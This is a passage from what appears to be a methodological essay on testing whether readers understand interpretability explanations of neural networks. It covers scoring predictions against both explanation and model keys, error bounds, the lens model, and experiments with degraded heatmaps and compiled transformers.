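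### Scoring well without the explanation

Readers who know the right answer to a prompt can often predict a good model's output without using the explanation, as with ordinary indirect object prompts. Language models used as readers can do the same.

Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested explanations of classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. Explanations that a language model wrote without examining the classifiers supported correct predictions 74% of the time, compared with 70% for their verified explanations and 50% for guessing. They then retrained each classifier without its most important input, such as glucose for diabetes. The score for the uninformed explanations fell to 60% according to the paper's table, or 68% according to its text, while the score for the verified ones stayed at about 70%.

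An unfamiliar task makes prior knowledge less useful. Arora and colleagues chose fake hotel reviews because people can identify them only about 60% of the time, and Colin and colleagues chose leaves that people can't tell apart by shape. Hase and Bansal instead picked questions so that the model was right on half of them, which means someone who always gives the true answer scores 50%.

Readers can also take a shortcut if the explanation gives away the answer. Colin and colleagues point out that if a heat map merely encoded the classifier's output, readers would score perfectly and learn nothing about how the classifier works. Tests usually address this by withholding the explanations and outputs for the test inputs. But if readers also can't look back at the earlier examples, the test partly measures memory. Arora and colleagues reduced this problem by giving one test question after every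 two practice examples. Readers can keep a circuit diagram in view during the test if it doesn't show the results they have to predict.

In counterfactual tests, people can use the model's original answer as a clue to its new one. When Hong and Roth made small changes to a question, such as replacing "all" with "some", people were right 82% of the time without any explanation. Many of those who did well on small changes had assumed that the model would give the same answer again. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose their edits so that half changed the model's output.

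A group with no explanation shows how well readers can score using only prior knowledge and other clues. Testing the same people before and after they see explanations requires fewer participants, but those people may improve through practice. Colin and colleagues criticise Hase and Bansal's design for this reason and use separate groups. They also include unrelated heat maps, a useful check on whether people improve just from having something extra to look at.

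Testers can also withhold parts of an explanation to find out which ones readers use. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, asked 50 people to judge whether a model had answered a question correctly. Participants were right 58.2% of the time when they saw only the question and the model's answer. Adding two simpler sub-questions didn't help (56.6%), but adding the model's answers to those sub-questions raised accuracy to 63.5%. Someone testing a circuit explanation could similarly remove the labels or arrows from a diagram.

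None of these controls shows why an explanation failed to help. With an incomplete circuit, balancing the questions can make a null result likely. On a test where GPT-2 Small gets half the indirect object prompts wrong, people who ignore the circuit and give the correct name score 50%. People who read the handmade circuit perfectly score about 57%, which is a gain of only about 15% by Mayne and colleagues' formula. This 7-point difference is smaller than the margin of error on every improvement that Hase and Bansal measured, so a study of that size would probably find no benefit even if nobody misread the diagram.

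## How does scoring against both separate the two errors?

A tester can tell whether a wrong prediction came from the reader or the explanation by marking every answer against both keys. This requires no extra participants. For each question, the tester only has to compare the model's answer, the answer the explanation implies and the reader's answer.

### Five outcomes

The invented fox diagram covers only the prompt "one fox, two". Suppose the researchers who drew it add a caption claiming that the model treats every noun ending in x this way and adds -es. The explanation now implies answers for other nouns, and some of those answers may be wrong.

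| Outcome | Prompt | Explanation | Model | Reader | Explanation key | Model key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | one box, two | boxes | boxes | boxes | Right | Right |
| Reader follows a wrong explanation | one ox, two | oxes | oxen | oxes | Right | Wrong |
| Reader departs from a right explanation | one lynx, two | lynxes | lynxes | lynx | Wrong | Wrong |
| Reader departs from a wrong explanation and is right | one ox, two | oxes | oxen | oxen | Wrong | Right |
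| All three differ | one ox, two | oxes | oxen | ox | Wrong | Wrong |

The prediction "oxes" is wrong because of the explanation, and "lynx" is wrong because of the reader. The answers "lynx" and "ox" get the same marks, so the tester has to compare the two keys to tell them apart. A reader who had followed the explanation would have been right about the lynx but still wrong about the ox, so the reader's error in answering "ox" didn't change the mark on the model key.

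An ordinary forward simulation test would count the answer "oxen" as a success. But the reader either misread the caption and happened to be right, or knew the English plural, so the explanation deserves no credit.

Silent items, such as "one child, two", don't fit this table because their answer on the explanation key is "cannot tell", which can't match the model key. The calculations below leave them out.

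"Oxen" may not be a reader error. The reader may have understood the caption but not believed it, which is sensible if the task is to predict the model. Hong and Roth told their participants to predict the model's answer rather than give their own view of the correct one. That instruction is useful, but it doesn't settle how far people should trust the explanation.

The tester can avoid this problem by asking what the diagram implies and, separately, what the reader expects the model to do. Someone who answers "oxes" and then "oxen" has understood the caption and disagrees with it. Asking both questions takes longer, and people may repeat their answer about the diagram when they predict what the model will do. The tester could check for this by having another group make only the predictions.

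### How the errors combine

A tester who knows how often the explanation is right and how often the reader follows it still can't calculate the reader's score on the model key, because that score also depends on which questions the reader gets wrong.

Take questions with two possible answers, all settled by the explanation. Let *f* be the per-item agreement between explanation and model, *u* the share of questions on which the reader gives the explanation's answer, and *b* the share on which the reader follows a right explanation. The other shares are then:

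- The reader follows a wrong explanation: *u* − *b*.
- The reader departs from a right explanation: *f* − *b*.
- The reader departs from a wrong explanation: 1 − *f* − *u* + *b*.

With only two options, a reader who departs from a wrong explanation must land on the model's answer. The reader's accuracy on the model key is therefore

*a* = *b* + (1 − *f* − *u* + *b*) = 1 − *f* − *u* + 2*b*.

The overlap *b* can't be larger than *f* or *u*. It also can't be smaller than *f* + *u* − 1, or than zero. Substituting these extremes gives

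|*f* + *u* − 1| ≤ *a* ≤ 1 − |*f* − *u*|.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) give the same limits in *Beyond accuracy*, which studies whether people and image classifiers make mistakes on the same pictures. They calculated how much two sets of right and wrong answers can overlap. Their result applies here if we treat the explanation key as the truth and mark both the reader and the model against it.

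Suppose the explanation is right on 80 of 100 questions and the reader follows it on 90. The 10 questions where the reader doesn't follow it could all be ones where it is right, all ones where it is wrong, or a mix unrelated to whether it is right.

| Number of questions | Departures only where explanation is right | Departures unrelated | Departures only where explanation is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
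| Follows a right explanation | 70 | 72 | 80 |
| Follows a wrong explanation | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Departs from a right explanation | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Departs from a wrong explanation | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| **Correct predictions** | **70** | **74** | **90** |

If the reader's errors are unrelated to the explanation's, the reader scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 on the model key. The reader then makes 26 wrong predictions out of 100, 18 by following the explanation and 8 by departing from it. A score on the model key alone shows the total but not this split.

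The reader's errors and the explanation's errors may be related. Readers probably slip more often on long chains of arrows, and Ameisen and colleagues found that their local models also became less accurate over more layers. If the same questions are hard for both, the reader will depart from the explanation more often on questions where it is wrong, and on two-option questions will score above the 74 expected if the errors were unrelated.

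### Why the tester can't divide by the ceiling

A tester who has only the model-key score might try to correct for the explanation's faults by dividing that score by the ceiling, *f*. If the explanation allows at most 80% and the reader scored 72%, the tester would conclude that the reader understood 90% of the explanation.

In the table, the reader follows the explanation on 90 questions in every column. Dividing the share of correct predictions by 0.80 gives 0.875 in the left column, 0.925 in the middle and 1.125 on the right. The last figure is impossible, since a reader can't follow an explanation on more than 100% of the questions. The method fails because it assumes that every correct prediction comes from following a right explanation, but some occur when the reader's mistake cancels a mistake in the explanation.

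A better formula allows for cancelling mistakes but assumes that the errors are unrelated:

*u* = (*a* + *f* − 1) ÷ (2*f* − 1).

It gives the correct 0.90 for the middle column, but 0.83 and 1.17 for the others. It also fails completely when *f* is one half, because every reader then has an expected score of 50%, however carefully they read. No formula can recover *u* from *a* and *f*, because readers with different values of *u* can have the same score. The tester has to measure *u* by marking the answers against the explanation key.

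With more than two options, a reader who departs from a wrong explanation may still miss the model's answer. The upper limit on accuracy stays the same, but the lower limit becomes *f* + *u* − 1, or zero if that is negative. For example, if *f* and *u* are both 0.3, a reader will match the model on at least 40 of 100 two-option questions, but could match it on none with more options.

Lucky matches also become rarer. If departures are unrelated to the explanation's mistakes and spread evenly over the other answers, then with *k* options

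*a* = *fu* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *u*) ÷ (*k* − 1).

In the worked example, this gives 74% with two options, 73% with three and just over 72% with the 14 options of the docstring task. A reader who departs from a wrong explanation's answer and still matches the model on a 14-option question probably knew something, since a random pick from the other options would match only one time in 13.

Luck also affects agreement with the explanation. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows how to interpret Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, as the share of answers that one party copied from another. If the explanation key is split evenly between two answers and the reader agrees with it 90% of the time, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, as expected from a reader who took 80 of 100 answers from the explanation and tossed a coin for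 the other 20.

The even split matters because if 90% of the answers in the key were "falls", someone who always answered "falls" would agree with it 90% of the time, even though kappa would be zero. The interpretation also assumes that readers guess when they don't copy. A reader who consistently takes an arrow to mean the opposite isn't guessing, and the tester would have to look at the wrong answers to notice this.

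### Telling followers from people who rely on what they know

Conflict items, where the answer implied by the explanation differs from the model's, can show whether readers are using the explanation at all. Whether a given item shows this depends on what readers would have answered without the explanation, which the tester can estimate from a group that doesn't see it.

The possibilities for a two-option question are:

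| Who agrees | Example | Reader who follows the explanation | Reader who relies on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | The model answers "boxes" | Right on both keys | Right on both keys |
| Explanation and model | The model answers "oxes" | Right on both keys | Wrong on both keys |
| English and model | The model answers "oxen" | Right on explanation key only | Right on model key only |
| English and explanation | The model answers "two box" | Right on explanation key only | Right on explanation key only |

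The last two rows are conflict items, but only the "oxen" row separates the two readers. In the "two box" row, both readers give the same answer for different reasons.

This is a problem for the indirect object circuit. By Zhang and colleagues' figures for the handmade version under mean ablation, 10,000 ordinary prompts would contain about 125 conflict items. On roughly 75 of them, the model prefers the wrong name and the circuit gives the right one. Anyone who knows English can also give the right name without using the circuit, so only the other 50 or so items, on which the model is right and the circuit is wrong, can show whether a reader used the circuit.

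Selecting questions on which the model is wrong is therefore not quite right, although it helps with a related problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, and chose questions so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A predictor that matched every correct output would still have to match 40% of the classifier's errors to score 70%.

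They recommend including extra model errors because this exposes predictors that solve the task themselves. But if the explanation also gives the true label on those errors, a predictor that follows it will give the same answers as one that solves the task. The tester needs questions where the explanation gives a surprising answer, whether or not that answer matches the model's.

Questions where the explanation clearly implies a surprising answer would also help to interpret small gains. In Poché and colleagues' study, explanations made little difference to most predictions. They note that this could mean either that the explanations contained little useful information or that the predictors didn't use it. If the predictors gave answers to such questions that differed from what the explanations implied, the second possibility would be more likely. If they followed the explanations and were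 still wrong, the errors would come from the explanations.

In counterfactual tests, readers may also fall back on the model's original answer. Hong and Roth measured how often language-model judges did this, and separately counted the cases where the original answer was wrong, because repeating it is clearly undesirable there. On a yes/no question, at least two of the four possible sources (the explanation, the model, common knowledge and the original answer) must give the same answer. With four or more options, a tester can choose questions on which all four differ, so that a single response is good evidence of its source.

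### Finding enough conflict items

A better circuit leaves fewer conflict items. If *f* is 0.95, a random set of 100 questions contains about five. A reader who departs from the explanation on 45% of conflict items would still follow it on all five about once in 20 tests, so five items are too few to show that a reader always follows it. If a reader follows the explanation on 50 out of 50 conflict items, the same 1-in-20 threshold rules out departure rates above about 6%.

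Recruiting more readers doesn't solve this. If a hundred people answered the same five conflict items, we would know precisely how people respond to those five, but little about how they respond to other conflict items.

Geirhos and colleagues similarly argue that when people and image classifiers are both nearly always right, their few errors are the most informative trials. They use a version of kappa to measure whether the errors coincide, and a tester could use it to check whether readers depart from the explanation mainly where it is wrong. But this measure needs a lot of data. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, on a scale from −1 to 1. And if the explanation is right on every question, the measure is zero for any reader who makes a mistake, so it can't distinguish between those readers.

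The solution is to oversample questions on which the model and the circuit disagree. The tester runs both on a large pool of questions and picks those out. Such a search can find cases like the ones in Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's lists of worst cases. In one, a Python function takes the arguments options, result, context, user, tag and error, in that order, and its documentation has already described context and user. The model's top answer is the next argument, "tag", while the circuit's is "result".

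Coders then need to check each candidate against the diagram and drop any for which the diagram doesn't determine an answer. The tester should draw conflict items at random from those that pass, rather than use only the most extreme ones. The worst cases can show that a circuit can fail, but people may respond to them differently than to more ordinary failures.

Oversampling distorts the overall score, so the tester has to reweight it. Suppose 5% of the pool are conflict items, and the test contains 50 of them and 50 other questions. A reader matches the model on 45 of the ordinary questions and on 10 of the conflict items. The raw score is 55%, but the estimate for the whole pool is

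0.95 × (45 ÷ 50) + 0.05 × (10 ÷ 50) = 0.865, or 86.5%.

Reweighting also changes the rate at which the reader follows the explanation. If the questions have two options, the reader follows it on 45 of the 50 ordinary questions and 40 of the 50 conflict items. The raw rate is therefore 85%, and the reweighted rate is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 89.5%.

Oversampling makes the overall score slightly less precise. For this reader, the score's standard error (the typical size of its random error) rises from about 3.4 percentage points with 100 random questions to 4.0 with the oversampled test. But the standard error of the departure rate on conflict items falls from about 18 points to 6, which seems well worth the small loss in overall precision.

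Telling participants that the explanation is wrong on half the questions would give them a good reason to stop following it. Feedback after each answer would have the same effect, so it is better to leave it until the end. It is still sensible to check that participants know the balance of right and wrong model outputs, as Hase and Bansal did with a screening test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, because people may otherwise assume the model is always right.

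### Graded answers and the lens model

Some questions about circuits have numerical answers, such as how far the model's preference for "Mary" will fall after an intervention. Readers will rarely give the model's exact number, so counting matches isn't useful, but psychologists who study judgment have a method for this case.

In Egon Brunswik's *lens model*, developed to study perception, a person can't observe the thing they are judging and has to infer it from imperfect cues. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical psychology in 1955. Ten psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four factors in their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on an IQ test was 0.47. This could mean that the psychologists used the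 inkblot results badly, or that the results contain only limited information about IQ. Similarly, when readers misjudge a circuit, a tester has to work out whether they misused the explanation or the explanation was incomplete.

Hammond and his collaborators developed an equation to separate the two causes, and Ledyard Tucker reformulated it in 1964. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, give it as

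*r*<sub>a</sub> = *G* *R*<sub>e</sub> *R*<sub>i</sub> + *C* √[(1 − *R*<sub>e</sub>²)(1 − *R*<sub>i</sub>²)].

To calculate the terms, a researcher fits two linear regressions on the same cues, one to predict the true values and one to predict the person's judgments. For a circuit, the cues would be what the diagram shows about each question, such as which boxes the experimenters suppress and how many arrows separate them from the output.

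| Term | Meaning in judgment research | Meaning in a circuit test |
|---|---|---|
| *r*<sub>a</sub> | Correlation between judgments and true values | How well the reader's estimates track the model |
| *R*<sub>e</sub> | How well the cues predict the true values | How well the displayed information can predict the model |
| *R*<sub>i</sub> | How consistently the person uses the cues | How consistently the reader uses the displayed information |
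| *G* | Correlation between the two regressions' predictions | Whether the reader uses the information in the way that best predicts the model |
| *C* | Correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained | Whether the reader knows something about the model that the cues don't capture |

Applying this directly can blame the reader for an error in the explanation. The regression for the model finds whatever use of the cues fits best, which may not be what the explanation implies. Suppose a diagram has every arrow's sign reversed, so that it implies a rise wherever the model's output falls. The regression would flip the signs, and *R*<sub>e</sub> would be high. A reader who followed the diagram faithfully would get a *G* of about −1, even though the researchers made the mistake.

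It is safer to use a single cue, the explanation's own numerical prediction. Provided that the reader and the model both correlate positively with it, *G* is 1 and the equation becomes

*r*<sub>RM</sub> = *r*<sub>RE</sub> *r*<sub>EM</sub> + *C* √[(1 − *r*<sub>RE</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>EM</sub>²)],

where R, E and M stand for the reader, the explanation and the model. The correlation *r*<sub>EM</sub> measures how good the explanation is and *r*<sub>RE</sub> how closely the reader follows it, so they play the parts of *f* and *u*. If the signs in the diagram are reversed, *r*<sub>EM</sub> is negative and the fault shows up in the right place.

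If *r*<sub>EM</sub> = 0.8 and *r*<sub>RE</sub> = 0.9, the reader's correlation with the model is 0.72 when *C* is zero. As *C* varies from −1 to 1, that correlation ranges from about 0.46 to 0.98. Dividing it by the explanation's quality also fails here unless *C* is exactly zero. At the upper end, for example, 0.98 ÷ 0.8 is more than 1.

*C* is usually small in judgment research. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite an average of 0.08 and leave the term out of their analysis. In the example, a *C* of 0.08 would raise the correlation only from 0.72 to 0.74. Ignoring *C* would be risky in tests of language models, however, because readers often know what a sensible model would answer without looking at the explanation.

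Correlations also ignore scale, so a reader who expects every effect to be twice its true size can still score a perfect 1. Scholten and colleagues object that the equation assumes people use the cues in the same way throughout. A reader who learns to interpret a diagram during the test will look inconsistent, so it would help to put the practice questions before the scored ones.

### What tests of circuits have measured so far

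No published study seems to score human readers of a circuit explanation against both keys. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers show people explanations of a model's mechanisms, have them predict its behaviour on new inputs, and compare their accuracy with a no-explanation baseline. That design measures whether explanations help, but it scores predictions only against the model key.

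The closest human test is probably in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026). ELIA is a web application that presents three kinds of analysis, including circuit graphs, with explanations written by a language model. Eighteen computer science students answered three multiple-choice questions about each kind. Novices averaged 95% correct, and the most experienced students got everything right.

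With scores this high, there are almost no reader errors to classify. The questions may have been easy, because in interviews the students often found the main circuit graph overwhelming and frequently relied on the facilitator for context. Eidt and Feldhus also checked the written explanations of circuits against the graph and verified 96% to 98% of the statements, but this doesn't show how often the graph's implications match the model's behaviour. They also found that ablating the circuits' features affected the output much more than ablating random ones, which suggests that the features matter but doesn't provide a model key for the students' questions.

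In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested 61 people without a machine learning background. Some used a tool for moving internal activity from one prompt's run into another's, and the rest used an existing interactive guide to how language models are built. The study measured general knowledge about how language models produce text, and the comparison between the tools was inconclusive. Participants did not have to predict a model's behaviour from a circuit. Lincroft and colleagues observe that almost all the evidence on how people read interpretability results comes from methods that don't describe mechanisms, such as heat maps.

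## What happens to readers when experimenters control how correct the explanation is?

Scoring against two keys sorts the errors after the test. Experimenters can sort some of them beforehand by controlling how correct the explanation is. If every reader gets a fully correct explanation, none of the wrong predictions can come from a false explanation. If experimenters randomly assign readers to more and less correct versions, any difference between the groups too large to be chance must come from the explanations.

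Xuan and colleagues kept correctness fixed by explaining only models simple enough to describe exactly. Baer and colleagues varied it, using four levels.

### An invented classifier

Experimenters need to know the true explanation to control how correct a given explanation is, so Baer and colleagues created both the data and the classifier. They generated curves of 200 points from a random walk, a line that moves up and down by chance. They then added either a peak, which made the curve Class A, or a valley, which made it Class B. The peak or valley covered 30 consecutive points at a random place. The random walk already had bumps and dips of about the same size, so people couldn't see which one decided the class.

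Participants believed an AI had classified the curves. A heatmap highlighted the part of each curve that the AI's decision was based on. It showed where to look, but not whether a peak meant A or B. To make the heatmap less correct, the researchers shifted it left or right at random until only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted region overlapped the true one. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same in every group.

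Each of the 200 participants saw explanations at only one level of correctness. They predicted which class the AI would assign to 20 practice curves, with feedback after each, and then to 20 test curves without feedback. Half the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Wrote down the correct rule |
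|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

The researchers ran two tests on each of their five planned comparisons. They used the first to check whether accuracy fell at all, and the second to check whether they could rule out a fall of 10 percentage points (two extra mistakes in 20 questions) or more.

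| Change in overlap | Fall in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 | −1.7 to 14.8 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | 14.6 | 7.0 to 22.2 | Meaningful fall |
| 100% to 55% | 16.5 | 9.0 to 24.0 | Meaningful fall |
| 85% to 70% | 8.1 | 1.9 to 14.2 | Meaningful fall |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 | −3.2 to 7.0 | No meaningful difference |

The first comparison is inconclusive, partly because scores in the 100% group varied much more than the researchers had assumed when they chose the sample size. Accuracy may not have fallen at all, or it may have fallen by more than 10 points.

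Baer and colleagues think the results point to a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which making the explanation less correct has little further effect. Accuracy was flat at the lowest correctness levels, but this is weak evidence for a threshold because the 70% group was only 4.4 points above chance and had almost no room to fall. The estimated drops in accuracy from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were also similar, and a steady decline that stops at chance would produce much the same pattern.

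### Many readers fail with a correct explanation

The average for the 100% group is misleading because it falls between two peaks in the scores, one near chance and one well above it. Of the 51 participants in this group, 23 scored at least 0.8. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 0.75. Damaging the heatmap therefore seems to have reduced the number of people who could do the task, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

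Reporting only the mean would hide differences between readers. The earlier formulas describe a single reader who follows the explanation on some share of the questions, so putting a group's average into them can be misleading. A group in which everyone follows the explanation most of the time needs different help from one in which half the people follow it nearly always and the other half guess.

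The low scores in the 100% group can't come from incorrect heatmaps, because all of that group's heatmaps were correct. Some may come from ambiguous questions. The random walk could partly hide a peak or valley, so even someone who applied the rule perfectly might not score 1. But ambiguity can't explain why so many people scored near chance when 23 others with the same kind of heatmap scored 0.8 or more.

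The shortfall still can't all be attributed to reader error. The heatmap marked the correct location but didn't give the rule, which participants had to work out from 20 rounds of feedback. Those who never worked it out hadn't misread anything in the explanation. The 100% condition therefore shows what people do with explanations that are correct but incomplete. To isolate misreading, the researchers would have had to tell participants that peaks mean A and valleys mean B.

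### What caused the further fall

The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, and the groups differed only in where the heatmap pointed, so the shifted heatmaps very likely caused the fall from 0.690 to 0.525. This is stronger evidence than comparing explanation methods can give. In the study by Colin and colleagues, for example, the heatmaps differed in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness.

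The sizes of the two shortfalls aren't comparable, though. Readers lost 31 points with correct heatmaps, which left the 100% group only 19 points above chance. Reducing the overlap to 55% removed another 16.5 points, or 87% of that advantage. The 16.5-point drop being about half of 31 therefore doesn't show that the heatmaps' errors matter half as much as everything else. If everyone had known the rule, the same shift might have lowered scores by far more than 16.5 points, or by far less if people could still recognise half a peak.

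The shift could also have hurt performance either during practice, by stopping people from discovering the rule, or during the test, by leading people who knew the rule to apply it to the wrong part of the curve. Both probably happened. Very few people in the 70% and 55% groups could state the rule, which suggests that most of them never learned it. In the 85% group, 17 people stated it, but only 8 of them scored 0.8 or more, compared with 12 of the 14 who stated it in the 100% group.

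An experimenter could separate these effects by giving everyone correct heatmaps in practice and then shifting the heatmaps for half the participants during the test. For circuits, this would distinguish teaching people with a bad diagram from testing people on a bad diagram when they already understand the mechanism.

Baer and colleagues also had no group without heatmaps, so they can't tell whether the 55% group did badly because its heatmaps contained no usable information or because the heatmaps drew attention away from the right place.

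### Overlap is not per-item agreement

In the group with 55% overlap, every heatmap was 55% right. The figure doesn't mean that the heatmaps were completely right for 55% of the questions and completely wrong for the rest.

If the researchers had instead made 55% of the heatmaps perfect and pointed the other 45% at an unrelated part of the curve, the average overlap would have been the same. A reader who knew the rule would get the first set right and about half of the second, scoring 0.55 + 0.45 ÷ 2 = 0.775. With every heatmap shifted by the same amount, that reader would see roughly half of each peak or valley. This might be enough to get nearly every question right, or the neighbouring bumps might confuse the reader and lower the score a lot.

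The heatmap alone doesn't imply a class, so per-item agreement can't be defined without a rule for reading it. A simple rule would be a program that checks only the highlighted points and outputs A if it finds a peak and B if it finds a valley. Running it on the test curves would give the ceiling for each group and show how many questions were ambiguous at 100%. The researchers have released their data and the code that generates the curves, so this should be possible without new participants.

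Until someone does this, the four levels can't be substituted for *f* in the earlier formulas. The results also don't imply that a circuit with 85% per-item agreement is good enough for readers, or that one with 70% is useless.

### The same description can be right or wrong

After the test, participants wrote the pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders marked each answer correct if it named the local peaks or troughs, and incorrect if it named something else, such as a trend. A third category covered people who reported no pattern or described only the heatmap, for instance by writing that the AI focused on the hot areas. The coders initially agreed on 173 of the 200 answers, with a kappa of 0.745.

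The number of correct rules fell from 14 out of 51 at full overlap to 2 out of 48 at the lowest, but this does not necessarily mean that people understood the worse explanations less well. The coders marked the answers against the rule that really decided the classes, which makes this a model key. Baer and colleagues point out that a participant could accurately describe what a misplaced heatmap highlighted and still be marked "incorrect".

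Someone who wrote, for example, that the AI looked for upward or downward slopes may have read the heatmaps well. If a heatmap is shifted too far to the left, it highlights mostly the rising part of a peak and the falling part of a valley. If it is shifted too far to the right, the reverse is true. But slope was a poor way to predict the AI, because the direction of the shift was random and a rising slope was equally likely in both classes.

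That person would have received credit under an explanation key. At 100% overlap the heatmap highlights the real peak or valley, so the 31 incorrect rules in that group can't result from misplaced heatmaps. The 33 incorrect rules at 55% could be misreadings, accurate readings of misleading heatmaps, or a mixture. The paper doesn't separate these cases, but someone could do so by comparing each released answer with the heatmaps its writer saw.

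Writing down a rule is also a different skill from using it. Of the 23 people in the 100% group who scored at least 0.8, only 12 wrote the correct rule. Nine wrote an incorrect one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to recognise the abstract curves without being able to describe them. A test of circuit explanations that relied on written summaries would probably fail some people who could predict the model well.

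People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% still agreed, although hardly anyone in those groups could predict what the AI would do.

### Earlier studies of right and wrong explanations

Three earlier experiments compared correct explanations with incorrect ones. In all three, participants saw the AI's answer before answering the problem themselves, so the results show whether bad explanations lead people to worse decisions, but not whether people could predict the AI.

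Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify birds. Each person saw 12 pictures, and the AI was right about six of them. Its explanations were correct for three of the six it got right and three of the six it got wrong. Some people got explanations as written descriptions, and others got them as three similar photographs. Non-experts in the text group named 49.3% of the birds correctly when the explanations were correct and 36.7% when they were incorrect. In the photograph group, the figures were 48.8% and 42.9%.

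A person who always copied the AI would have scored 50%, so the non-experts with correct explanations may mostly have been copying it. Their behaviour in the photograph group supports this. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 91% of the time after a correct explanation and 65% of the time after an incorrect one.

Correct explanations sometimes made experts less accurate. When the AI was wrong, experts who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time after seeing incorrect photographs, but only 29% after seeing correct ones. The correct photographs all showed the species the AI had named, which probably made the wrong answer look convincing.

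This follows because Morrison and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the species that the AI named. They checked the written descriptions against a field guide. One description was incorrect because it gave a Cerulean Warbler a grey head, which the species doesn't have. If the network had mistaken a shadow for a grey head and relied on it, that description would have been accurate about the network despite being wrong about the bird. The study therefore varied how well explanations supported the AI's answer, which is different from how faithfully they described the network.

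The same is true of *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), in which 160 people classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The AI's answers were always correct, so anyone who copied them would have scored 100%. For one group, the researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write explanations that described features of the wrong style.

| Help during the main task | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, without help |
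|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

The difference between correct and incorrect explanations was significant while people had the AI's help. Baer and colleagues report that incorrect explanations also made people worse at doing the task alone afterwards, but the 9-point difference in the later test wasn't significant (p = 0.085), and Spitzer and colleagues concluded that the data didn't support their hypothesis.

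Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated chatbot. Thirteen answers were correct, and six of those came with a misleading explanation. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out but gave the reason that the other words were colours, when they were the names of flowers. The students were significantly less accurate on these six puzzles than on the seven with good explanations, although their confidence didn't differ significantly. The study is small, and the two sets contained different puzzles, so Cabitza and colleagues rightly call it exploratory.

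These experiments show that clearly wrong explanations can do harm even when the answer is right. A more basic limitation for a comprehension test is that they had no true account of a mechanism against which to compare the explanations or the readers' understanding. Nobody knew how the bird classifier or GPT-4o had reached its answers, and the chatbot was only a mock-up.

### Compiled models

Researchers already know the mechanism inside some small transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a readable program into a transformer's weights. The program is written in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute. Researchers can use these models to check whether their interpretability tools find the known mechanism. They could also use them to check whether readers understand a diagram of it.

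Miller and colleagues studied one such model. It reads a string of letters and, at each position, outputs the fraction of letters so far that are *x*. For the string *y, x, z, x, w*, its outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

Suppose an experimenter gives two groups the same diagram, but one box is correctly labelled "counts *x*" for the first group and incorrectly labelled "counts *x* and *z*" for the second. The second diagram implies the outputs 0, 0.5, 0.667, 0.75 and 0.6. It agrees with the model until the first *z* appears and disagrees from then on. If the test asks for the final output for each of 100 strings, and 20 of them contain a *z*, the false diagram's per-item agreement is exactly 80%. The experimenter can set this to any level by changing the number of strings with a *z*.

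This avoids the problem with overlap and identifies every conflict item in advance. It also makes the answers easy to interpret. On the string above, a reader of the false diagram who answers 0.6 has followed it, and one who answers 0.4 has not. General knowledge gives readers little help, because nobody has strong expectations about which letters an unfamiliar model counts.

Compiled models would also allow an experiment that Baer and colleagues recommend. Their simulated AI was always right, so an explanation that was true of the AI was also true of the task. A programmer could compile a model that has a deliberate bug, such as a model that is supposed to count only *x* but also counts *z*. Readers would have to choose between an explanation that matches the model and their own idea of what the model should do. This matters for circuits because the handmade indirect object circuit fails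 mostly where GPT-2 Small makes mistakes.

### Even a known program has no single circuit

Knowing the program isn't enough to fully determine the circuit. In the letter-counting model, one connection runs directly from the input to the attention head that does the averaging. The model uses only the position of each letter from this connection. Miller and colleagues show that whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on which ablation is used.

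If researchers replace its activity with zeros, the head loses the positions and the model fails, so the connection must be in the circuit. If they replace it with activity from another string, the positions stay the same, because the first letter is in first place in every string. The model then works as before, so the circuit doesn't need the connection.

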